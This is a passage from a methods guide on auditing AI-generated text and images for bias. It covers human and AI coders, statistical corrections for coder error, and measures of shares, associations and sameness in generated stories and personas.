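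Coders who agree closely enough to replace one another can still all miss the same thing. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which students and staff at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India looked for harmful output from image generators. During preparatory sessions, some participants in Nigeria objected to a generated image of a cat's eye, because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Two coders in London who didn't know of this association could agree perfectly that the image is harmless.

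Once somebody has pointed out the association, an auditor can add it to the codebook with examples, and a trained coder from anywhere can apply it. Much of what members of a portrayed community know can enter an audit this way, provided they help write the codebook and not only apply it. Some judgments, such as whether a story treats an old man with respect, are hard to capture in written rules. For those, the auditor needs more than one coder from the portrayed group, because a single person can't show whether the group agrees. Krippendorff says that coders should reflect the diversity of the people who will use the findings, and that two may not be enough.

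Some disagreements between coders may be worth keeping. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, argue that coders sometimes differ because the text supports more than one reading. It may give too little information, as when a love story never identifies a partner's gender, or so much that it invites several interpretations. Sometimes the meaning is clear but two categories fit it equally well. The usual response is to tighten the instructions until everyone agrees. That is often sensible when two categories fit, but Baden and colleagues warn that when the text gives too little or too much information, it can produce reliable data that misrepresent the text.

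Unlike ordinary error, a disagreement between groups of coders can be replicated. Suppose that four people, two over 70 and two under 30, code whether a character in each story overrides an older person's wishes. If alpha is 0.85 within each pair and 0.45 between the age groups, the codebook works for both groups but they read the stories differently. The auditor should recruit another pair of each age and see whether the split returns. If it does, the audit should report the share of stories coded as containing an override separately for older and younger coders. If alpha is 0.45 within the pairs as well, age doesn't explain the disagreement, and the auditor should first check the wording of the codebook entry.

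## Using AI models as coders and correcting their errors

At four minutes a story, one person needs about 133 hours to code 2,000 stories. A coder model, an AI model that assigns the codes in place of a person, can finish them overnight and repeat the work whenever a company updates its generator. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on coding text with AI models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under certain conditions, but 48 of the 85 disregarded validation.

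A coder model that is right 95% of the time still needs validation, because it can get the share of outputs in a category badly wrong.

### How an accurate coder can double a share

Suppose 100 of 2,000 generated stories, or 5%, include a disabled character. The coder model correctly identifies 90% of these stories (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity). It therefore marks 90 of the 100 stories that include a disabled character and 95 of the 1,900 that don't. The audit reports 185 stories, or 9.25%.

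The coder classified 94.75% of the stories correctly, while answering "no" every time would have been correct for 95%.

False alarms outnumber misses because they can come from 1,900 stories, while misses can come from only 100. With these error rates, the two would cancel out only if a third of the stories had a disabled character. The coder overcounts anything rarer than that and undercounts anything more common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for imperfect AI judges generally.

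An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards. Let θ be the true share, *p* the reported share, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The coder's "yes" codes consist of real cases it caught and other stories it wrongly marked:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.05, the true share.

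In practice, the auditor has to estimate the error rates by comparing machine codes with hand codes, and small mistakes in them matter. If the auditor put the specificity at 94%, the corrected share would be 3.9%, and at 96% it would be 6.1%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected share:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

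Here *n* is the number of machine-coded stories, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of hand-coded stories without and with the feature. If the auditor knew the error rates exactly, the margin of error for 2,000 independent stories would be about 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor estimates the rates from 200 hand-coded stories, 10 of which have the feature, the margin is 3.9 points. Machine-coding a million more stories would reduce it only to 3.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity.

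Those 200 hand codes alone would give a margin of 3.0 points, so in this example the auditor would do better to ignore the machine codes than to correct them this way. The correction makes more sense when the hand-coded set isn't a random sample of the outputs. For instance, an auditor can include extra real cases in the set because the formula uses the two error rates separately.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that looked for similar items in different reviewers' reports on scientific papers. The judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 9%. To allow for this uncertainty, the study drew new error rates and resampled whole papers in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. When the judge marked fewer pairs as similar than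 false alarms alone would produce, the formula gave a negative share of similar pairs, which the study set to zero. The study also had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

### Errors that differ between groups

Most audits compare groups, models or platforms. If the coder's error rates are the same everywhere, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), or 0.85 in the example. A real gap of 20 points shrinks to 17, and the errors can't create a gap or reverse one. But error rates may differ. Suppose that one generator often describes tired characters who need to sit down, and the coder mistakes some of them for disabled characters:

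| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Reported share | 9.25% | 5.45% |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The coder's errors have created an apparent difference between two identical generators. Correcting both results with A's error rates widens the gap, so that A seems to write disabled characters ten times as often as B. The errors can also hide a real difference. If B's true share were 9.3%, the coder would report about 9.25% for both.

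*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two AI judges marked test answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

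High overall accuracy does little to protect an estimate from bias. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which a coder looks for side effects in 10,000 patients' notes. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their analysis. A coder with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. A second coder, with 93.6% accuracy, missed 25% of side effects among treated patients but only 1% among untreated patients, and produced an estimate of 0.37. A third, with 93.8% accuracy, missed far more among untreated patients and produced an estimate of 1.43. The estimates from the two more accurate coders were further from the true effect (by 0.63 and 0.43) than the estimate from the coder with random errors (0.38), and one was too low while the other was too high.

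### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Coder models can also disagree about real texts. Yang and Wang had eight models score essays from a trial of a reading programme for young children. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44.

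Baumann and colleagues tested the problem on a larger scale by repeating 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. Even the best models led to a different conclusion from the human codes about 31% of the time, averaged over hypotheses with and without a real difference. A researcher free to pick any tested model and prompt could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human codes showed none. The risk of a wrong conclusion was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed well, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

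Those models went up to GPT-4o and are now several generations old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. One task was to code incivility in American legislators' tweets. Republicans appeared less uncivil than Democrats when experts coded the tweets, but more uncivil with all ten combinations of generative model and prompt. Eight of those ten reversed results were statistically significant.

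Prompt wording may matter less than the choice of model. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment with 100 prompts, from 32-word terse instructions to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, in which the wording hardly affected the measurements. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that adding examples or detail to a prompt explained very little of the risk of a wrong conclusion. But rewording a prompt can change a borderline result, so *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends repeating the coding with several models, several prompts and several runs of each. Repeating the coding shows how easily a result changes, but several models can share an error, as the ten combinations did.

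### Combining machine codes with a hand-coded subset

Two related methods use machine codes for every output and hand codes for a random subset. They are called prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. For a single share and a yes-or-no code, both come down to nearly the same arithmetic:

1. The coder model codes all 2,000 stories and marks 185.
2. The auditor draws 200 stories at random, and people code them without seeing the machine codes.
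3. The auditor compares the codes. Suppose the model marked 22 of the 200, of which 11 are real cases, and left 178 unmarked, of which one is a real case.
4. The auditor applies these rates to the full set. Half of the 185 marked stories is 92.5, and 1/178 of the 1,815 unmarked stories is 10.2. Together they make 102.7 stories, or 5.1%.

The hand codes alone would have given 12 in 200, or 6%. By chance, the subset contained too many marked stories (11%, compared with 9.25% in the full set), and the method adjusts for that. Fiedler gives the formula for PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference:

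estimate = hand-coded share + λ × (machine share in the full set − machine share in the subset)

The weight λ sets how much the machine codes count. The best value here is the rate of real cases among marked stories minus the rate among unmarked ones, 11/22 − 1/178 = 0.494, which again gives 5.1%. The original method sets λ to 1, which trusts this coder too much. With the true error rates from the example, the approximate margins of error are:

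| Method, with 2,000 independent stories | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 hand codes alone | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, error rates from 200 hand codes | ±3.9 points |
| Combined estimate, λ = 1 | ±3.1 points |
| Combined estimate, best λ | ±2.4 points |

According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

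The best combined estimate, which uses 200 hand-coded stories, is as precise as one from 316 hand-coded stories alone. The model therefore saved one person from coding 116 stories, which would have taken less than eight hours. Setting up the model may take more work than that. If its specificity were 99%, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 580 hand-coded stories. Automated coding is therefore worthwhile when the model is very accurate, or when the auditor will reuse it on many sets and only needs to check a subset of each.

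Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, can also use other information, such as a story's genre. The auditor divides the stories into groups and predicts the human codes in each group with a statistical model trained on the hand-coded stories in the other groups. A story without a hand code keeps its prediction. A hand-coded story gets its prediction plus a correction. To calculate the correction, the auditor subtracts the prediction from the human code and divides the result by the story's chance of being selected for hand coding.

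If each story has a 10% chance of being selected for human coding, each correction is multiplied by ten because it stands for ten stories. For example, if the prediction is 0.5 and the human code is 1, the story's value becomes 0.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.5. This value isn't meaningful for a single story, but the average over all the stories estimates the true share without systematic bias, however inaccurate the coder model is. The auditor can then compare averages between groups.

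This guarantee depends on knowing each story's chance of selection. Hand-coding the easiest or most doubtful stories breaks it, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn. But the chances needn't be equal. In the example, the auditor could hand-code 92 of the 185 marked stories and 108 of the others, then weight them to account for their different chances of selection. This would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points. However, the 108 unmarked stories would often include no real case, and the usual formula would then understate the uncertainty about what the coder missed.

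Egami and colleagues tested this on real data, estimating shares from 100 hand codes and labels from an older AI model. On a misinformation task, the model was right 77.6% of the time, but the share calculated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9.0 points. Combining the hand codes with the model's labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with hand codes alone to 4.3. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, combining them barely reduced the error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

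In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's study of tweets, the correction brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the expert result. But when they hand-coded a tenth of the tweets, the best generative model gave an interval 0.30 wide, compared with 0.25 for the hand codes alone, and the worst gave 0.46. Combining three open-weight models narrowed the interval to about the same width as with the hand codes alone. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that corrections reduced false findings but missed many more real differences. On average, 1,000 hand codes alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used AI codes.

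All these methods treat the hand codes as correct. If human coders overcount disabled characters, the corrected share will be too high. Two people should therefore code the subset independently and settle their disagreements. When several outputs come from the same prompt, auditors have to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts.

### How a recent audit set up its coder

Sojib and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 594 stories about people of different ages, and published their full coding instructions so readers can check how they did it. They coded each story in a separate session with tools and user settings switched off. The model had to choose from fixed categories and was not told which model had written the story or the age given in the story's prompt.

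This blinding was only partial. Most stories for older and younger adults stated the protagonist's age, so the coder could usually infer the condition. The instructions also described the work as a study of "age representation in AI-generated fiction". The coder had to give age cues and an estimated age before identifying who solved the problem, and had to list age stereotypes in the same answer. A coder that has just estimated a character's age as 74 may be more likely to code a grandson's advice as substantial help. Coding age and help in separate requests would reduce that risk.

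Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a comparison with human codes, a second coder model or a repeated run. Sojib and colleagues leave human validation to future work. The ages stated in some stories partly check the default age of about 30, but the codes for help and problem-solving have no such check.

Some of the findings could hold even if the coder made many errors. Younger characters helped older protagonists in 55% of stories, while older characters helped younger protagonists in 30%. If the true share were 42.5% for both, the coder could have produced the reported gap by recording help for 22% of the older protagonists who had none and missing it for 29% of the younger ones who had it. Errors that lopsided seem unlikely, but hand-coding 100 stories with older protagonists and 100 with younger ones would show whether they occurred. Much smaller errors could produce the 11-point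 gap in who solved the problem.

Claude was a sensible choice of coder in one respect, because the stories came from Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama, and a coder from the same model family as the generator may share its assumptions. For example, if a family of models associates surgeons with men, the generator may write about a surgeon without using a pronoun, and the coder may record the surgeon as a man. Sojib and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Gemini software they used to measure how alike the stories were.

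A coder from a different model family can still make more errors on one model's outputs than on another's, though. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 was a poor judge of answers by its relative Gemma 3. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 0.18 more than guessing would give, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's answers. But Mistral Large, an unrelated model, had a similar gap (0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's). Something about Gemma 3's answers apparently made them hard to judge, so the family connection can't be the whole explanation.

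### Measuring faces and skin tone

Software that measures faces is also a coder, and its errors can depend on lighting, makeup and the person shown. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Image generators often add warm, cinematic lighting, which makes skin look darker in the raw pixels. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale.

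To reduce this effect, Balestri's software evened out the contrast and blended the result equally with the original image. It then took the brightest pixels in the background as white and adjusted the colours of the whole image to match. Using only the background avoids treating warm-toned skin as a lighting problem, but this can go wrong if the brightest thing behind the person is an orange lamp. Next, the software masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, grouped the remaining pixels by colour, and matched the main colours to the nearest shade on three skin-tone scales.

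Women's skin measured darker than men's. Balestri looked at the images and noticed that many women wore blush or other warm-toned makeup on the cheeks, which the mask did not exclude. The difference may come partly from this makeup. White balance can't remove the error, because makeup affects the measurements of one group more than the other. An auditor could measure the forehead separately, or have people code the images for makeup and compare women and men without it.

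Balestri used the software package DeepFace to code gender, race and age, and reported no check against hand codes. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the Gemini model's images as white. Yet about 15% of those images had a skin tone of type IV or darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, so at least one image in ten had a skin tone that dark and was labelled white. These labels may still be right, since race and skin tone are different things, but only hand codes could show how often viewers would agree with them.

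Face software can also make far more errors on some groups than on others. Balestri cites a 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, in which commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for more than 30% of darker-skinned women. If such software coded a set of AI-generated images of doctors, it could undercount black women.

### A protocol for automated coding

An auditor who decides to use a coder model can proceed as follows:

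1. Choose a coder from a different model family than any generator in the audit, and record its exact version and settings. An open-weight model has the advantage that others can save it and rerun the coding later.
2. Develop the coding prompt on outputs from outside the sample. Include the codebook's borderline cases and a "cannot tell" option, then freeze the prompt and register it before the main coding. Report every model and prompt tried.
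3. Give the coder one output per session, without the generator's name, the original prompt or the hypothesis. Use separate requests for codes that could influence each other.
4. Recode part of the sample with a second model and a second prompt, and report whether the main result changes.
5. Draw a random subset for hand coding from every group that the audit compares, and record each output's chance of selection. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within three points takes about 200 hand-coded non-cases per group.
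6. For each group, publish the same table of codes as for two human coders, with the model as one of the two. Report the combined estimate beside the raw machine share and the share from the hand codes alone.

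## Measuring shares, associations and sameness in the coded set

After coding, the auditor has a table with one row for each character and must reduce thousands of rows to a few numbers. Each of these numbers leaves something out. For example, a generator that makes every nurse a woman and every electrician a man can still come close to the right share of women across the two jobs.

### Shares and their spread

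Suppose that women are 10% of the people a model generates for some occupation and 30% of its real workforce. An auditor can describe the result in at least six ways:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | Generated share − reference share | −20 points |
| Ratio | Generated share / reference share | 0.33 |
| Largest-category share | Share of the most common category | 90%, against 70% in the workforce |
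| Match probability | Σ*p*² | 0.82, against 0.58 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ *p* log₂ *p* | 0.47 bits, against 0.88 |
| Effective number of categories | 2 to the power of the entropy | 1.4, against 1.8 |

The gap between two shares and their ratio can rank groups differently. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, an audit of AI-written occupational personas, white workers were on average 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce and black workers 9 points below. But black people are only about 13% of employed Americans, so a loss of 9 points removes most of them. The ratio is roughly 0.3 for black workers and 0.6 for white workers. Ratios, however, can make small differences look large, since a rise from 0.5% to 1% counts as a doubling. Reporting both shares lets readers calculate either measure.

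The other four measures describe how concentrated the outputs are. Match probability is the chance that two outputs picked at random have the same code, which makes it useful for names. In Sojib and colleagues' set of stories, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, so two of those protagonists picked at random would share the name 94% of the time.

Entropy is zero when every output has the same code. It is 1 bit for an even split between two categories and 2 bits for an even split among four. For a 90/10 split, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. To make entropy easier to interpret, Rios-Sialer uses a conversion from ecology called the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. None of these four measures shows which category is more common. A set with 90% women has the same entropy as one with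 90% men, so an auditor also needs a gap or a ratio.

### Shift and slope

Gaps can cancel out when an auditor averages them over many occupations. Suppose that women are 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three occupations:

| | Occupation 1 | Occupation 2 | Occupation 3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 20% | 50% | 80% | |
| Generator A | 6% | 50% | 94% | 0 points |
| Generator B | 33% | 67% | 89% | +13 points |

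Generator A exaggerates the existing majority in both lopsided occupations, but its average gap is zero. Generator B shows too many women everywhere. A regression on the reference shares separates the two patterns. It uses odds, which are the number of women divided by the number of men:

ln(odds in the output) = *a* + *b* × ln(odds in the workforce)

The intercept *a* measures the shift, a general tendency to show too many or too few women. The slope *b* measures exaggeration. A generator that matched the workforce would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Generator A has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, while generator B doubles the odds in every occupation, so *a* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and *b* = 1. A slope below 1 would mean the generator makes occupations look more mixed than they are.

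### One answer for every occupation

*Generating the Modal Worker* used all of these measures except the ratio, match probability and the effective number of categories. The researchers prompted four models with "Generate a profile for:" followed by one of 41 occupations and "in the United States". They made each request in a fresh context, and the model filled in seven fields, including name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 produced 1,000. The reference standard was the 2023 workforce.

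| Model | Largest gender share in the median occupation | Largest racial share in the median occupation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. Average gender entropy ranged from 0.15 bits for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the workforce.

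This is modal generation, and it turns a slight preference into a total one. If a model assigns a 55% probability to a doctor being a woman and always returns the likelier answer, all its doctors are women, and at 45% they are all men. The direction of the gap therefore depends on which side of 50% the model's estimate falls, which need not be the stereotypical side. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the workforce's, and in 20 of those 27 a mostly male occupation became mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, but most of the chefs generated by each of the four models were women.

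No single measure is enough. Women made up 78% of the engineers Gemini generated but 15% of real engineers, a gap of 63 percentage points. Yet the largest-category share was 78% in the output (women) and 85% in the workforce (men), so by that measure the generated engineers were more varied than real ones.

Averages over occupations can also hide large skews within individual occupations. Gemini's racial entropy averaged 1.26 bits, close to the workforce's 1.32, but 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks were Hispanic, when the real shares were about 52% and 40%. Mistral over-represented Asian people among biologists by 87 percentage points, and DeepSeek over-represented them among librarians by 82 points.

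The result may depend partly on the wording, since the study used a single prompt template and a request for one profile could be read as asking for a common kind of worker. The researchers suggest comparing "a typical engineer" with "a random engineer", which would show whether users can get more variety by asking for it.

### Averages that disagree

The study summarises its results both as average gaps and as regression shifts, and the two don't always match:

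| Group | Average gap | Shift in the pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points |
| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points |
| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points |
| Women | Modestly positive | −6.1 points |

Some disagreement between the average gap and the shift is to be expected. The average gap gives every occupation the same weight. The shift is the distance between the fitted curve and the workforce at the median occupation, which for women is one where they hold about 36% of the jobs. The curve also comes from a "robust" regression, which gives unusual occupations less weight. A few extreme cases, such as Mistral's biologists, can therefore raise the average gap a lot but hardly move the shift.

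The pooled figure for women is harder to defend. It shows a negative shift, but when the researchers fitted each model separately, three of the four shifts were positive (+10.7 points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek and +6.9 for Mistral) and only Gemini's was negative (−7.6). For Asian workers the reverse happens, with negative shifts in three models and a positive pooled one. Gemini's negative result for women also depends on the type of regression. The ordinary regression coefficients in the appendix put women about 1 point above their workforce share instead of 7.6 below it. The separate results are more reliable than the pooled ones, which are better ignored.

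The significance tests don't resolve this question. Recalculating the p-values from the published coefficients shows that the tests compare the fitted share at the median occupation with 50%, but the relevant comparison for women is 36%. The robust regression's standard errors are also very small, apparently because it treats every persona as independent, although the evidence about occupations in general comes from only 41 occupations. With the ordinary regression's standard errors and the 36% comparison, none of the four shifts for women is statistically significant, though GPT-4's comes close.

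The slopes also need careful interpretation because the study put the workforce share itself into the regression instead of its log-odds. On that scale, a generator that copied the workforce exactly would have a slope of at least 4, but the ordinary regression's p-values test for a difference from 1. Gemini's slope for women in that regression is 4.7, about what an exact copy would produce. The slopes of the other three generators, from 9.6 to 11.5, indicate exaggeration.

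The persona counts also differ without explanation. The study reports more than 1.5 million, but 31,000 profiles for each of 41 occupations come to 1,271,000. The difference wouldn't change the percentages much, and the count could be checked against the data the researchers have published.

### Categories that overlap in the official figures

The deficit for white workers remains significant in all four models under the corrected test, but part of it may come from how the government counts. One clue is that the four average gaps for race add up to −11 points. If both sources had put nearly everyone into exactly one of the four groups, the gaps would add up to almost zero, because one group's share could rise only if another's fell.

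The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains that Hispanic people may be of any race and that most of the Bureau's publications count them both within the race groups and separately. The Bureau reports that 89% of Hispanic people in the labour force were white in 2023. The models could also give a persona more than one label, but did so less than 1% of the time. A worker whom the government counts as both white and Hispanic therefore usually appears in the personas as Hispanic only.

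Official figures, for example, put housekeepers at 74.0% white and 51.9% Hispanic. If 89% of Hispanic housekeepers are white, as nationally, about 46% of all housekeepers are both. A generator that matched these proportions exactly, but wrote only "Hispanic" for the Hispanic housekeepers, would appear to have 28% white housekeepers, and an auditor would report a false deficit of 46 percentage points.

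For the whole workforce, the same calculation gives an apparent deficit of about 17 points. Judging by the sum of the gaps, the figure is nearer 11 for the occupations in the study. So between a third and a little over half of the 31-point deficit for white workers could come from the counting. Only about 1 point of the deficit for black workers could, because only 5% of Hispanic people in the labour force are black.

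The overlap is a bigger problem for another of the study's findings, a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity". The study estimated the real share of multiracial workers by adding up the shares of the four groups and subtracting 100. For cooks this gives 69.1 + 17.2 + 7.0 + 39.6 − 100 = 33%, compared with almost none in the personas. But the sum can't measure multiracial workers, because the Bureau leaves people who report two or more races out of the single-race groups and puts them in a separate category, which made up 2% of the labour force. According to the study's own appendix, the estimate mostly reflects Hispanic workers who also report a race. The models may well write too few multiracial people, but the shortfall is probably only one or two percentage points.

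An auditor can avoid the problem by coding Hispanic ethnicity and race in separate columns, or by finding a reference whose groups don't overlap, such as "white, not Hispanic". Auditors can quickly check any set of categories by adding up the gaps.

### Searching for associations

An auditor without a particular pattern in mind can also search the whole table for characteristics that occur together unusually often. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as "Jewish" or "low income", and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to jail. Three AI models then recorded the character's other characteristics, and a characteristic was coded "unknown" when they disagreed.

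The search starts from a cross-tabulation. Gillespie's love stories provide a small one:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 50 | 7 |
| Software engineers | 7 | 41 |

*Cramér's V* measures how strongly the rows and columns are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

*V* = √[χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1))]

Here *n* is the number of characters, *k* is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected without any association. For this table, χ² is 56.2 and *V* is 0.73, a very strong association.

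*Lift* is calculated for one cell of the table, as a category's share within a group divided by its share overall. Women are 88% of the graphic designers and 54% of all the characters in the table, so the lift is 1.6.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested each whole table first and kept it only if the association was statistically significant and *V* was large enough. From those tables, they kept only the cells that were significant and had a lift of at least 2.

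That cut-off can miss associations with common categories, because lift can never exceed 1 divided by the category's overall share. With women at 54%, the maximum is 1.84, so no job could pass the test for an association with women, however lopsided it was. The design partly makes up for this by also fixing the character's gender and recording the job. An auditor with only one table is better off using the gap for common categories and lift for rare ones.

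Searching for associations also produces false alarms. The 79 characteristics in *StereoTales* form 5,774 pairs across different attributes. If an auditor tested every pair for one model at the 5% level, up to about 290 would look significant even if no pair were associated.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank / number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that finding and all those ranked before it. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to the number of tests. With five tests:

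| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

The first version yields four findings and the second, stricter version only one. The second is valid however the tests depend on each other. This suits tests on the cells of a table, where a high count in one cell leaves fewer characters for the others. Le Jeune and colleagues used the stricter version for individual cells and the milder one for whole tables.

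The study found 1,580 distinct associations. Many were harmless, such as older characters being retired. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated the associations, and about 15% of those the models produced counted as harmful stereotypes. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Every model, including recent ones that score almost perfectly on multiple-choice tests of bias, had at least 20 harmful associations.

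Correcting for many tests guards against chance findings, but not against findings produced by the coding or the prompts. The researchers checked the AI coders by hand on only 30 stories, in English and French, and did not do this for the other eight languages. The AI coders contradicted the human codes 4.8% of the time and answered "unknown" for another 8.7%. The prompts also asked for stories that reveal many details about the character's background, so they probably produced more explicit associations than an ordinary request would.

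### Correct shares, wrong combinations

A third characteristic may explain an association between two others. In English, the models made harmful associations with Christian characters, which Le Jeune and colleagues trace to the models' tendency to portray Christians as working-class Latin American immigrants. A table with two variables can't separate religion from class and origin. To separate them, the auditor needs the joint distribution, which gives the share of each combination of religion, class, origin and the associated characteristic.

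Single shares can all be right while the combinations are wrong. Here are two sets of 100 doctors:

| | Reference | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Women over 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Women under 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Men over 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Men under 50 | 25 | 5 |

Both sets are half women and half over 50, but one has only a fifth as many older women as the other. An audit that checked gender and age separately would miss this difference.

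Some combinations are too rare to study in ordinary output. Rios-Sialer's stories about a nurse had almost no male nurses and no same-sex couples, so counting couldn't show whether the two were associated. To test this, Rios-Sialer wrote openings for Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue. After "At the altar, the nurse and her partner", the average score for a same-sex couple was 0.007. With "his partner", it rose to 0.199. The model evidently linked male nurses with same-sex relationships. The default to a female nurse was so strong that some stories avoided a male nurse despite the opening, for example by introducing a male hero and making the nurse his bride. Because the auditor chose the openings, these figures describe the model's associations, not what users receive from normal requests.

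*Generating the Modal Worker* also measures how salary varies with occupation and gender. The salaries the models invented ranked the occupations fairly well, correlating at 0.73 to 0.80 with official earnings. Men actually earn more than women in the same occupation, by a median of $7,592 a year, but three of the four models had a median gap of zero. Modal generation limits this comparison, because a model that makes every electrician a man produces no salaries for female electricians.

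With many variables, an auditor can compare correlations instead of separate cells. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had a small model answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. They compared a version fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts with one that was only told which group to represent. The fine-tuned version came closer to the human answers on single questions and slightly closer to the size of the correlations between questions. But it matched the pattern of those correlations less well, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.16 for the other version, where 1 is a perfect match. Two random halves of the human respondents matched at 0.999.

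The study covers only one model and multiple-choice answers. Its correlations come from group averages because the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person completed the whole survey. Correlations are easier to calculate for generated stories because each character has a full set of codes.

The obstacle to measuring combinations of attributes is usually how many there are. Two genders, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 cells for every occupation, and many will be nearly empty. Reference data are also limited, since the tables that *Generating the Modal Worker* used don't give gender and race together for individual occupations. It is better to specify the few combinations that matter before collecting the data.

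### Sameness without a codebook

All these measures depend on categories that someone thought of in advance. Stories can also be alike in ways that nobody listed, such as their pace or how they end. Researchers measure these similarities with embeddings, the lists of numbers that Sojib and colleagues used to calculate how close stories were to each other.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, used embeddings to ask how much of the range of human writing a model reaches. They count two texts as neighbours if the distance between them is below a set radius. To set it, they measure the distance from each human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour and take the median. They then calculate:

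- **Coverage:** the share of human texts that have at least one model text as a neighbour.
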